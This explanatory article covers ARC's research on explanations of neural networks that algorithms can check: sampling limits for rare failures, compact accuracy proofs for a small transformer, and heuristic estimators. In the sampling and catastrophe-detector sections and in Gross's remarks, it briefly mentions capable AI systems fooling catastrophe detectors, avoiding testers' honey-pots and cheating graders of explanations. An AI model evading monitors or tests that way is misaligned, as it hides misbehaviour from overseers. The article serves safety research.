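# Explanations of neural networks meant to be checked by algorithms rather than read by people

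## How an algorithm can use an explanation of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training process sets, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Anyone with a copy of the network can see these numbers, but nobody can yet work out what the network will do by reading them. Most researchers who try to explain networks write for other people, in diagrams and sentences. A smaller group wants explanations that a second algorithm could use to prove, estimate or score something about the network's behaviour, even if no person understood them. The main organization pursuing this idea is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

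### Weights, layers and activations

The simplest kind of network, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, takes a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple function to every entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. A network with two such hidden layers computes

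M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x))

where x is the input, W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the tables of weights, and φ is the simple function. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define deeper networks the same way, with more tables. The values that come out of φ along the way are the activations, one for each "neuron" in each layer. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

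The largest language models have trillions of weights, and even toy networks have a lot. The warm-up round of the public contest in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) uses a network with 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons, which has 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights.

In an interview with Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, who studies the insides of networks at Northeastern University, described training as strengthening connections when the answer is right, weakening them when it is wrong, and repeating this billions of times. Nobody writes down how the finished network gets its answers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover this by reverse-engineering the computation, usually so that people can understand it. Its two basic questions, according to Bau, are what information the activations carry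 and what the network does with it. The difficulty is making sense of the signals, since a computer scientist can record billions of them from an artificial network in minutes, whereas a neuroscientist can spend five years on a handful of neurons in a mouse.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers trying to explain neural networks first looked for single neurons that matched single concepts, turned in 2023 to combinations of neurons, and then found that different teams' maps of the same model disagreed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire estimated that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts such readings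 can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with an innocent meaning could do something else in combination with others. A partial explanation can help a person and still be useless to an algorithm that calculates with it, because the calculation also needs the parts that nobody has explained.

### A model, a claim, an explanation and a checker

Proposals for explanations of this kind differ in their mathematics but share five parts. The model is the network with its weights. The input distribution fixes which inputs count and how often each one occurs. It might be every string of 100 bits with equal probability, or the messages that people type into a chatbot. Nobody can write down the chatbot distribution. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) remarks in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the only way to learn how often people ask for homework help is to measure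 it. The claim is a statement about the model's behaviour over the distribution, such as "the answer is right on at least 95% of inputs". The explanation describes, in words, mathematics or a formal language, how the network produces that behaviour. ARC's texts often call it "advice" and write it π. The checker is an algorithm that takes the model, the claim and the explanation and returns a verdict.

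The explanation reduces the amount of computation the checking algorithm has to do. A network that reads 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to run. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which only the first 10 bits affect the output. Given that fact, the algorithm can compute the average output exactly with 1,024 runs, one for each setting of those bits.

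Verdicts come in three kinds, and it is easy to read more into one than it can bear.

A proof can guarantee a lower bound on a network's accuracy, such as 95%. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes two extremes of proof length. A brute-force proof checks every input and gives the tightest possible bound, but it is extremely long. A trivial proof shows in one line that accuracy is at least 0%. An explanation is worth having if it yields a compact proof, which is much shorter than brute force but still gives a useful bound.

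An estimate is a best guess. If the checker returns 95%, the true value may be 93% or 97%, and further facts about the network may change the estimate. ARC came to prefer estimates to proofs because a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those that make no real difference, which loosens the bound it gives.

An explanation's test score measures how well the explanation predicts what the network does. Cammarata, for example, describes a neuron in an image-recognition model that fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. He reads it as a detector of pointed objects. A program could use the sentence "this neuron fires for pointed objects" to predict the neuron's activation on new pictures, and then compare the predictions with the real activations. A score of 95% would show that the sentence predicts that neuron well on those pictures, not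 that the model is 95% accurate at any task.

The scheme also separates finding an explanation, checking it and reading it, which usually go together when one person explains something to another.

Before an algorithm can use an explanation, a person or an algorithm has to find it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, says the organisation's plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than a 50% chance.

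A false step makes a proof fail, so when an algorithm checks a proof, it doesn't matter where the explanation came from. ARC's estimators have no such safeguard. *Competing with sampling* deliberately does not require the estimator to verify the explanation π, partly because some true facts have no short proof. For example, a training process might try many random networks and keep an extremely unlucky one. An algorithm that watched could record this, but it could not briefly prove it to an algorithm that had not watched. An estimate can therefore be only as good as the process that produced the explanation.

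The scheme does not require a person to read π, and the checker returns the same verdict whether or not anyone has.

### What sampling can measure

Sampling is an alternative to any checker, and it needs no explanation. It means drawing N inputs at random, running the model on each one and averaging the outputs. If the outputs have variance σ², the mean squared error of this average is σ²/N, so the typical error is σ/√N. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is 0.5/√10,000, or half a percentage point, which is just about small enough to tell 49% from 50%.

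Sampling is hard to beat because this error formula doesn't depend on the network's size or complexity. A model with a trillion weights needs no more samples than a small one with the same variance, though each run takes more computation. Christiano gives the example of a current language model, GPT-5.6, working on randomly generated mathematics problems. Running the model is enough to measure its success rate, but nobody can predict that rate by analyzing how the model works.

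Sampling estimates the probability of rare events poorly. If an event has probability p, N runs contain Np instances of it on average. For a failure with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, 100,000 runs have about a 90% chance of containing no failures, which gives an estimated rate of zero. Most of the remaining cases contain exactly one failure, and the estimate is ten times too high. Wu and colleagues put the break-even point at p = 1/N, below which sampling is worse than always guessing zero. This is because, for small p, the mean squared error of sampling is about p/N, while that of always guessing zero is p².

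N runs without a failure are still good evidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. But a million such runs are not enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a trillion. A system that handles billions of requests would fail thousands of times at the first rate and probably never at the second.

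More runs also would not fix the problem that the samples come from a distribution the tester chose. AIcrowd, the platform that hosts ARC's contest, points out that a sufficiently capable AI system is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots", situations that testers set up to tempt it into misbehaving. The inputs on which such a system would misbehave may therefore be missing from the test.

### Three conditions, each one in a million

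In *Competing with sampling*, ARC researcher Eric Neyman uses a made-up case to show how much computation an explanation could save. In a simple plan for making a model M safe, developers build a catastrophe detector C, a classifier that marks each output of M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). They then search for the input distribution D on which catastrophes are most frequent, while training M to make them less frequent there. This requires computing the probability of catastrophe, which is the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from D. Neyman grants that a real detector would be imperfect and that a model smarter than its detector might fool it, but his example concerns the difficulty of computing this probability.

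Suppose that someone examines the inside of C and finds that it outputs 1 only when three conditions, P₁, P₂ and P₃, all hold. Suppose also that the structure of M and D makes the three conditions independent, so that one of them holding makes the others no more likely. If each condition holds with probability 10⁻⁶, then

P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Plain sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to produce one catastrophe on average, which would take about 32,000 years at a million runs a second. Someone who knows the structure can instead estimate the three probabilities separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply them. At the same speed, this takes about three seconds.

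Three million runs is only a rough figure, because a million runs contain one instance of a one-in-a-million condition on average, and more than a third of the time they contain none. Estimating each probability to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs per condition, or 300 million in total. Plain sampling would need more than 10¹⁹ runs to be as accurate, which is still about 100 billion times as many.

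This shortcut is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If one rare kind of input, with probability 10⁻⁷, triggered all three at once, each condition could still hold one time in a million, and measuring them separately would give the same results as before. But the real probability of catastrophe would be at least 10⁻⁷, so the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would be too low by a factor of at least 100 billion. A checker that assumes independence would return the wrong number with no sign of trouble. The explanation therefore has to be right about whether the conditions are independent, which sampling them separately can't reveal.

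### Why ARC does without a reader

A person can understand the three-condition explanation from one sentence, but ARC doesn't expect explanations of real networks to be that simple. *Competing with sampling* predicts that networks will in general consist of mathematical structures far too complex for people to fully understand. An explanation of such a network would be written in some formal language, could be as large as the network, and "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net".

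An explanation that is as unreadable to people as the weights could still be useful. The weights are enough to run the network on one input at a time, whereas a good explanation would let an algorithm compute averages over all inputs, including the probability of things that have never happened. ARC says it aims for a full understanding that only an algorithm has, while most interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that people have. Winer describes the hoped-for pipeline: watch training, record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights, turn the record into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Much of this is still a plan. Other researchers disagree with the premise and hold that safety work needs people who understand the mechanism.

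### Chronology

- November 2022: Christiano, Neyman and Mark Xu publish *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on giving best-guess arguments a formal definition.
- 2024: Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others publish compact proofs about a small transformer, the type of network behind language models; ARC responds with a way to score explanations in bits.
- 2024: The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports a method that beats plain sampling at estimating rare outputs of small language models, though not a direct search for the inputs that cause them.
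- November 2025: Neyman sets out the matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that an estimator with a suitable explanation can always do at least as well as sampling.
- May 2026: Wu and colleagues publish an estimator that beats sampling on wide networks with random weights.
- June 2026: ARC and AIcrowd open the public contest to estimate a network's average output from its weights.
- August 2026: Christiano returns to ARC as executive director and gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.
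- October 2026: The contest's second phase closes; AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* notes that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling.
- December 2026: Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that a stronger conjecture, on which such estimators would always strictly beat sampling, is false; an internal OpenAI model found the counterexample.

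## Compact proofs of how accurately a model performs

A proof is the strictest result a checker can give about a network, and the hardest to get. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network's internals makes it practical to prove things about the network. They trained very small transformers on one task, worked out how the models performed it, and used that understanding to write programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. ARC funded the project, though it now considers proof too strict a standard.

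Jason Gross, who led the work, came to it from software verification. In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), he gave two reasons for wanting proofs about networks: a proof covers every input, including the rare ones on which a model might behave badly, and it is hard to fake. AI systems may end up writing most of the explanations of other AI systems, and whoever grades those explanations will need a test that a powerful system can't pass by cheating. OpenAI once had a GPT model label the neurons of another GPT model, and Gross finds it hard to say how far anyone should trust the labels. If the system produced a proof instead, the proof's length and the tightness of its bound would show how much it had understood.

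Gross compares compact proofs with causal scrubbing, a test that randomizes whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour survives. He objects that "the whole network" passes this test perfectly as an explanation of itself. Rewarding short descriptions doesn't fix this. If a network always outputs the largest of its input numbers, "it computes the maximum" is short and correct but leaves out how. A proof has to derive the answer from the network's particular weights, and someone who knows how the weights produce that answer can do this with less computation.

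### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Each input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as 12, 50, 7, 30, and the model should output the largest, here 50. The paper calls the task Max-of-K, with K = 4 in the main experiment. The transformer has one layer, 8,320 weights and no MLP neurons. Its only nonlinear step is in an attention head.

The head scores each number in the list, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and outputs an average of the numbers' contributions, weighted by share. The conversion uses the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores, so a small lead in score becomes a large lead in share. The model's computation splits into three paths. The "QK circuit" sets each number's share, the "OV circuit" turns each number into points for or against each of the 64 possible answers, and the direct path adds points that depend only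 on the last number in the list. The model outputs the answer with the most points.

Gross and colleagues found that the attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, whatever the last number is. Since e^1.24 is roughly 3.4, a 50 gets 3.4 times as much attention as a 49 and about 480 times as much as a 45. The OV circuit then copies whatever gets the attention. The direct path and the order of the numbers barely matter. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this can make the answer wrong only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

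The 151 models differed only in their random seeds, and each trained on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of all possible lists. They all worked in much the same way and averaged 99.92% accuracy over every possible list.

### A program and an argument about it

Each proof has two parts, C and Q. C is a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument that, for any model M′ of this architecture, trained or not,

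C(M′) ≤ the accuracy of M′

For a particular model, the researchers run C on its weights and get a number b. The record of that run, together with Q, proves that the model is right on at least a share b of all inputs. Q is short and stays the same for every model, so the record makes up almost all of a proof's length. The researchers measure that length by counting the arithmetic operations in C, and they don't include the time spent finding the proof.

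Researchers use what they know about the model to design C, the program that computes a lower bound on its accuracy. If C relies on the model giving more attention to larger numbers, and is run on a model that works differently, the bound still holds but is low. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge explanations in mechanistic interpretability, treats such proofs as a test for explanations obtained by any other method. Those explanations can then be compared by how tight a bound they allow and how much computation the proof takes.

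Gross wrote Q by hand, not in a proof assistant (software that checks each logical step). Q also treats weights as exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds them, and the paper leaves the rounding to later work.

### How the cubic proof works

The simplest version of C runs the model on every input and counts the right answers. With 64 possible numbers in each of four places, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, and checking them all takes about a minute. Each additional place multiplies the work by 64. At K = 20 there are about 10³⁶ inputs, and Gross and colleagues estimate that checking them would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

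The "cubic" proof avoids this by using a few facts about the model. Take the list 12, 50, 7, 30. The model is right if each of the 63 wrong answers gets fewer points than the right answer, 50. For each wrong answer, the proof calculates an upper limit on its lead over the right one by adding up the most that each source of points could contribute to that lead. It calculates the direct path's contribution exactly. It assumes the worst case for the order of the numbers, which loosens the limit only slightly because order hardly matters in these models.

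The numbers themselves are harder to deal with, because their contribution depends on all four at once. But that contribution is a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that if two places hold different numbers x and y, then changing both to one of those numbers, either x or y, makes things at least as bad for the right answer. So the lists 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30 can stand in for 12, 50, 7, 30. If the model gets both of them right with the places before the last in their least favourable order, it gets the original right too. Gross and colleagues call these simplified lists "pure sequences".

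The proof has to use the attention shares that the actual weights produce. A cruder argument would use only the fact that a weighted average is never worse than its worst component. That is easy to prove, but it doesn't rule out a model that puts all its attention on the 7 and ignores the 50, so the guaranteed accuracy would be 0%.

This leaves about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million, one for each combination of the largest number, the last number, a third number, and how many times that third number appears. C then calculates what share of all inputs the successful cases cover. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 30, and two of the first three places hold numbers below 50. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such lists. If the check succeeds for 45 of the 50 possible smaller numbers, the result also holds for any mixture of those 45, so the proof counts 3 × 45² = 6,075 lists as correct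 and the rest as errors.

C saves further work by computing a few tables once, such as the attention score for every pair of numbers, and looking up entries as needed. The number of operations grows with 64³ × K², hence the name "cubic". The total is about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, and the guaranteed accuracy averages 95.3% across the 151 models.

The paper estimates that brute force takes 2⁴⁷ operations, which would make the cubic proof four million times shorter. That estimate seems too high, because it implies 8 million operations per input for a model with 8,320 weights. Something like 65,000 would be more natural, and would make the cubic proof about 30,000 times shorter.

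Gross told Filan that the only insight the cubic proof needs is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, with everything else treated as error. The proof computes all the attention scores rather than using the discovery that attention grows steadily with size.

The cubic proof also works on longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, for K = 5, 10 and 20 and for a larger vocabulary at K = 10. With the original vocabulary, the proof guarantees accuracy of 94.1% at K = 5, 91.4% at K = 10 and 88.4% at K = 20, in under two minutes.

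### The trade-off between length and tightness

Some proofs require no understanding of the model and just run it on some of the inputs. Running it on half guarantees an accuracy of about 50%. These proofs fall between the trivial proof and brute force, and they form a straight line on a graph of guarantee against length. An explanation contributes something only if its proof lies above this line. With the same amount of computation as the cubic proof, brute force would cover about one input in 30,000 and guarantee an accuracy of 0.003%.

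Besides brute force and the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues built 100 cheaper strategies out of variants of a few techniques, and ran them all on each of the 151 models. The main results for K = 4 were:

| Proof | Operations | Average guarantee | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
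| Sub-cubic, simplifying the attention matrices as one product | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, simplifying each attention matrix separately | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

A sub-cubic proof can't cover every combination of three numbers separately, so it relies on more of the interpretation. Larger numbers get more attention, so a third number well below the maximum gets very little. The proof therefore uses a worst-case bound for all sufficiently small numbers instead of checking each one.

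The strength of a guarantee also depends on how the proof combines its bounds, as the "mean+diff" trick shows. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where both depend on y. When y is 0, f is 0 and g averages 10. When y is 1, f is 10 and g averages 0. In both cases, g can differ from its average by up to 1, so the sum is never below 9. A proof that minimizes f and g separately gets 0 and −1, for a total of −1, because it takes f from one value of y and g from the other. If it first moves the average of g for each y into f, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. The trick raises the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with the same amount of computation. A weak guarantee can therefore come from misunderstanding the network or only from combining the bounds loosely.

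Random sampling would give a tighter bound on average accuracy for the same amount of computation. The cubic proof takes about as many operations as 500 runs of the model, if a run takes 65,000 operations. Five hundred random lists would usually contain at most one failure, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the accuracy is above 99%. The proof guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%, so the model could still get nearly 800,000 lists wrong, while the actual number averages about 13,000. The guarantee therefore can't rule out a failure that happens once in a million inputs.

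Filan raised this worry with Gross, who replied that the proofs already work case by case. He said the same method can be used to give some inputs more weight, or to try to prove that a certain kind of failure never happens. He added that the bounds might be much worse.

### Does a shorter proof show more understanding?

Gross and colleagues draw two conclusions about understanding from these results. To test them, they measured how much understanding a proof uses by its "unexplained dimensionality", the number of numbers someone would still have to fill in by observation after accepting everything the explanation assumes. The brute-force proof assumes nothing, so it has to record 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only its tables, which have about 2¹⁴ entries.

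Across the 102 strategies, proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter. This is their evidence that compact proofs require understanding, and they argue that compact proofs also provide it. In one strategy, they replaced the direct path's separate points for each last number with a single average, and the guarantee hardly changed, so the direct path can't depend much on the last number.

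The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers who designed the proof strategies already knew how the model worked and built each one by choosing which facts to assume. They call the result suggestive and acknowledge that none of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

They also conclude that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Many of the sub-cubic proofs assume that the 64 × 64 table of attention scores follows one pattern, in which each number has a fixed size score. In a typical model this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one, but the ratio varies from seed to seed. Among proofs of the same type and length, models closer to the pattern tended to get higher guarantees. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee at K = 4, and for between 22% and 42%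 in the other settings.

Across all the proofs, regardless of type, those that use more understanding tend to give *worse* bounds. The researchers explain that using more understanding means compressing more, and compression loses something unless the network follows the explanation exactly.

### Why structureless noise compounds

The part of the attention matrices outside the main pattern is small, looks random and seems to do nothing. When Gross and colleagues set the part of the attention that depends on position to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Ordinary interpretability tests likewise replace the unexplained parts with zeros, averages or random values, but a proof has to replace them with the worst values they could take.

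A small made-up calculation shows what this costs. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices with an inner width of 32. Suppose every leftover entry in each matrix is either 0.1 or −0.1, with random signs. An entry of the product is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each of size 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. Because the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically around

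√32,768 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.02

If all the signs happened to agree, it would be

32,768 × 0.0001 ≈ 3.3

A proof that hasn't ruled out this agreement must allow for noise of 3.3, about 180 times the typical value. Each further matrix of the same width would multiply this gap by √32, or about 5.7. The attention scores of neighbouring numbers differ by 1.24, so the typical noise of 0.02 would hardly matter, but noise of 3.3 could reverse their order, and the guarantee would fail.

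For a network this small, the solution is to multiply the matrices and inspect the result, but even that takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. In the table above, a proof that simplifies the attention matrices as one product guarantees 67.5% accuracy. Simplifying each matrix separately lowers the guarantee to 31.6%, because the proof must then assume the worst about how the leftovers combine.

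Filan objected that even in big models, multiplying matrices takes little compute compared with running the model on every input. Gross agreed, but said the main difficulty comes from nonlinear functions such as ReLU between the matrices. The proof then has to consider all the ways these functions might interact, which soon takes as much compute as running the model on every input.

Gross compares proving how accurately a model performs to explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would have to describe the growth processes and also show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison that can kill at tiny doses. Interpretability researchers spend little time ruling out such effects. His paper speculates that there is often no short, readable reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. It suggests settling for guarantees about the typical case, which is the starting point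 for ARC's heuristic explanations.

### Clock arithmetic and other group operations

The max-of-K model has no neurons, so the obvious next test was a network with them. Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross studied networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. These networks represent each number as an angle on a circle. Earlier researchers had explained much of the rest of the network but treated the neurons as a black box.

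Gross told Filan that the neurons together carry out a numerical integration. Each contributes one thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the area. The curve repeats around the circle, so sliding it along doesn't change the area. This symmetry means that checking a different answer amounts to reshuffling the neurons, so the proof mainly has to show that one sum is positive, without examining each answer separately.

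For this part of the network, the computation takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights plus the number of inputs, while brute force takes as many as their product. With 10,000 of each, that would be 20,000 steps instead of 100 million.

However, Gross calls the bounds "kind of bad". The researchers know which rectangles the network uses but not why the errors cancel as well as they do, and a proof can't rely on cancellation that nobody has explained. Gross says that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, it turned out that he had misunderstood something about the network.

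Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross then moved to group operations, a broader family of rules for combining two things into one that includes clock arithmetic and the composition of rotations. They first write down an idealized version of the weights and use the symmetry of the group to prove that it always gives the right answer by some margin. Then they bound the difference between the idealized network and the real one. If the difference is smaller than the margin, the real network is right too. Essentially all of the computation goes into bounding this difference.

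Gross says that his methods for bounding errors in Max-of-K carried over exactly to both of these projects, and he expects them to work for any network built on matrix multiplication. That is encouraging, but all three tasks have exact answers that a mathematician can write down, and the last two are symmetric by definition. Filan doubted that language would have such symmetry. Gross replied that he means a looser kind of symmetry. For example, a language model presumably treats synonyms alike, so a proof could handle them as one case.

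### What Gross expects for larger models

By 2025 Gross did not expect compact proofs about the large models that companies deploy, unless someone first retrained them to be easier to interpret. Without retraining, he thought the best possible approach was to run the model on the data and merge nearly identical inputs, such as two texts that differ only in the capitalization of a word. He guessed that using most existing interpretability results that go beyond this would make the bound useless.

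He was more hopeful about high-stakes uses where a developer would accept extra cost and a modified model. The developer could fine-tune the network to suppress noise that does nothing. Other noise is a side effect of parts that do useful work elsewhere, and for that he suggested rearranging the network's internal directions systematically. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, but confirming this means checking every pair. A deliberate arrangement could come with a bound on the overlaps that takes little compute. He saw no fundamental obstacle to this, but he thought it would take a great deal of difficult work.

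Gross told Filan that the research began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way to measure how good an explanation is. By this measure, he said, current work in mechanistic interpretability looks horrible, partly because researchers tend to explain a small part of a model on a small part of its data, which hardly shortens a proof about the whole. He thinks they should try to cover the entire network and dataset, and give most attention to the nonlinear steps.

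Gross's project at the time used crosscoders. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations across all its layers as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The plan was to assume that the crosscoder describes the model perfectly, then bound the error this assumption introduces by running features through the model, singly and in pairs, instead of running every input as brute force would. The computation would grow with the square of the number of features, and he had not yet worked out whether it would be less than brute force requires.

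Most of the explanation in such a proof would come directly from training, and the proof would be valid even if nobody had examined the features. Gross still wanted to examine them, because pairs of features that interact strongly show where the description fails. He expected the guarantee to be vacuous unless the dictionary had nearly as many features as the dataset had examples.

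## Heuristic explanations: estimates that assume no structure until it is pointed out

The noise that loosened the bounds on the largest-number transformer hardly affects its answers, but a proof has to allow for its worst case. This is why the Alignment Research Center considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. Slides on compact proofs from the Topos Institute (2024) give an example of how loose such bounds can be. The largest gap between two entries in a row of one matrix product was about 1.8, but a bound built up recursively through the separate matrices was about 97.

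To discount errors that look random, a proof would have to rule out any hidden pattern in them, and it is very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. Nobody has proved that 0 makes up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, though mathematicians expect it. Cryptographic hash functions scramble their input into output that looks random, and nobody can yet prove that this output has no hidden pattern either.

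In one image-recognition network, a neuron that detects curves feeds another curve-detecting neuron in a later layer, and the weights between them seem to explain what the later neuron does. A proof about the later neuron would also have to show that the network has no "anti-early curve detector", a neuron that cancels the first one's signal. Interpretability researchers already assume, informally, that there isn't one unless somebody finds it.

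ARC wants algorithms to be able to use heuristic explanations, which assume no structure except what someone has pointed out and give a best guess on that basis. For example, a heuristic explanation treats the digits of π as uniformly random and estimates that a tenth of them are 0. The estimate is defeasible, meaning that pointing out further structure can change it. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, instead of assuming the worst about any structure that might exist.

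### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the rule behind the default guess. If you have estimates for the probabilities of A and B, and know nothing about how A and B are related, then estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and revise this if you later notice a connection. More generally, the default guess for the average of a product is the product of the averages. They don't claim to have invented the rule, which the mathematician Terence Tao stated in nearly the same form in 2012. Their case for it is that someone who has to guess has no reason to prefer a positive correlation to a negative one.

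The estimate for Neyman's catastrophe detector, with its three one-in-a-million conditions, uses the same multiplication. The detector's structure made those conditions independent, whereas here independence is only a starting assumption.

The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits. Trying every 256-bit input to see whether one produces all zeros would take 2²⁵⁶ runs. But we can estimate the chance by assuming that the inputs to each operation inside the function are independent. Every output bit is then 0 half the time, so a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. If we also treat the 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs as independent, the chance that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Anyone can shift this estimate by an amount on the order of 2⁻²⁵⁶, but an argument that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking.

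### Twin primes below one million

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but the presumption of independence gives an estimate of how many there are below any given number.

About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, and when N is a million, ln N is about 13.8. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold for about one x in 13.8², or one in 191, which gives 5,239 pairs. This estimate is a little crude because small numbers are prime more often than large ones. If we instead use a chance of 1/ln x for each x, square it, and add up the results, we get 6,247.

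Now suppose someone points out that every prime above 2 is odd. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd. An odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random, so the estimate doubles.

Divisibility by 3, in contrast, lowers the estimate by a quarter. A prime x greater than 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. The chance that x + 2 is not a multiple of 3 is therefore one-half, compared with two-thirds for a random number. Each larger prime lowers the estimate further in the same way, but by a smaller fraction.

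| Fact added | Estimated pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Only how common primes are | 6,247 |
| If x is odd, so is x + 2 | 12,494 |
| Division by 3 | 9,370 |
| Division by 5 | 8,785 |
| Division by all larger primes | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

Together the corrections raise the original estimate by about 32%. A conjecture by Hardy and Littlewood implies that no further correction matters for large N. The conjecture fits the data, but nobody has proved it.

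A true and relevant fact can make the estimate worse. In the second row of the table, the fact about odd numbers, on its own, takes the estimate from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept that even an ideal estimator will sometimes become less accurate when given a valid argument, and that someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

They also distinguish two reasons why an estimate can be off, which are chance and a connection that nobody has noticed. Between 10,000 and 10,100, for example, the simple method predicts about one pair of twin primes, and by chance there are four. An unnoticed connection matters if the question is instead how often x and x + 1 are both prime. The same reasoning gives the same estimate of 6,247 pairs below a million and, extended to all numbers, a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one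 of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 was wrong because the calculation accounted for chance but not for the possibility of a connection like this one.

### What a heuristic estimator takes in and returns

A proof verifier takes a statement and a purported proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a similar program for uncertain arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression Y, such as a network's average accuracy written in terms of its weights, and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ in a formal language. It returns a number, its best guess at Y given those arguments. No single argument is conclusive, so the estimator has to combine them, even when one is a reason to think Y is large and another a reason to think it is small. With no arguments, it returns a default guess.

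Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, each digit is estimated at 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

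The 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If someone can prove that X is at least 0, then some argument keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
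- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

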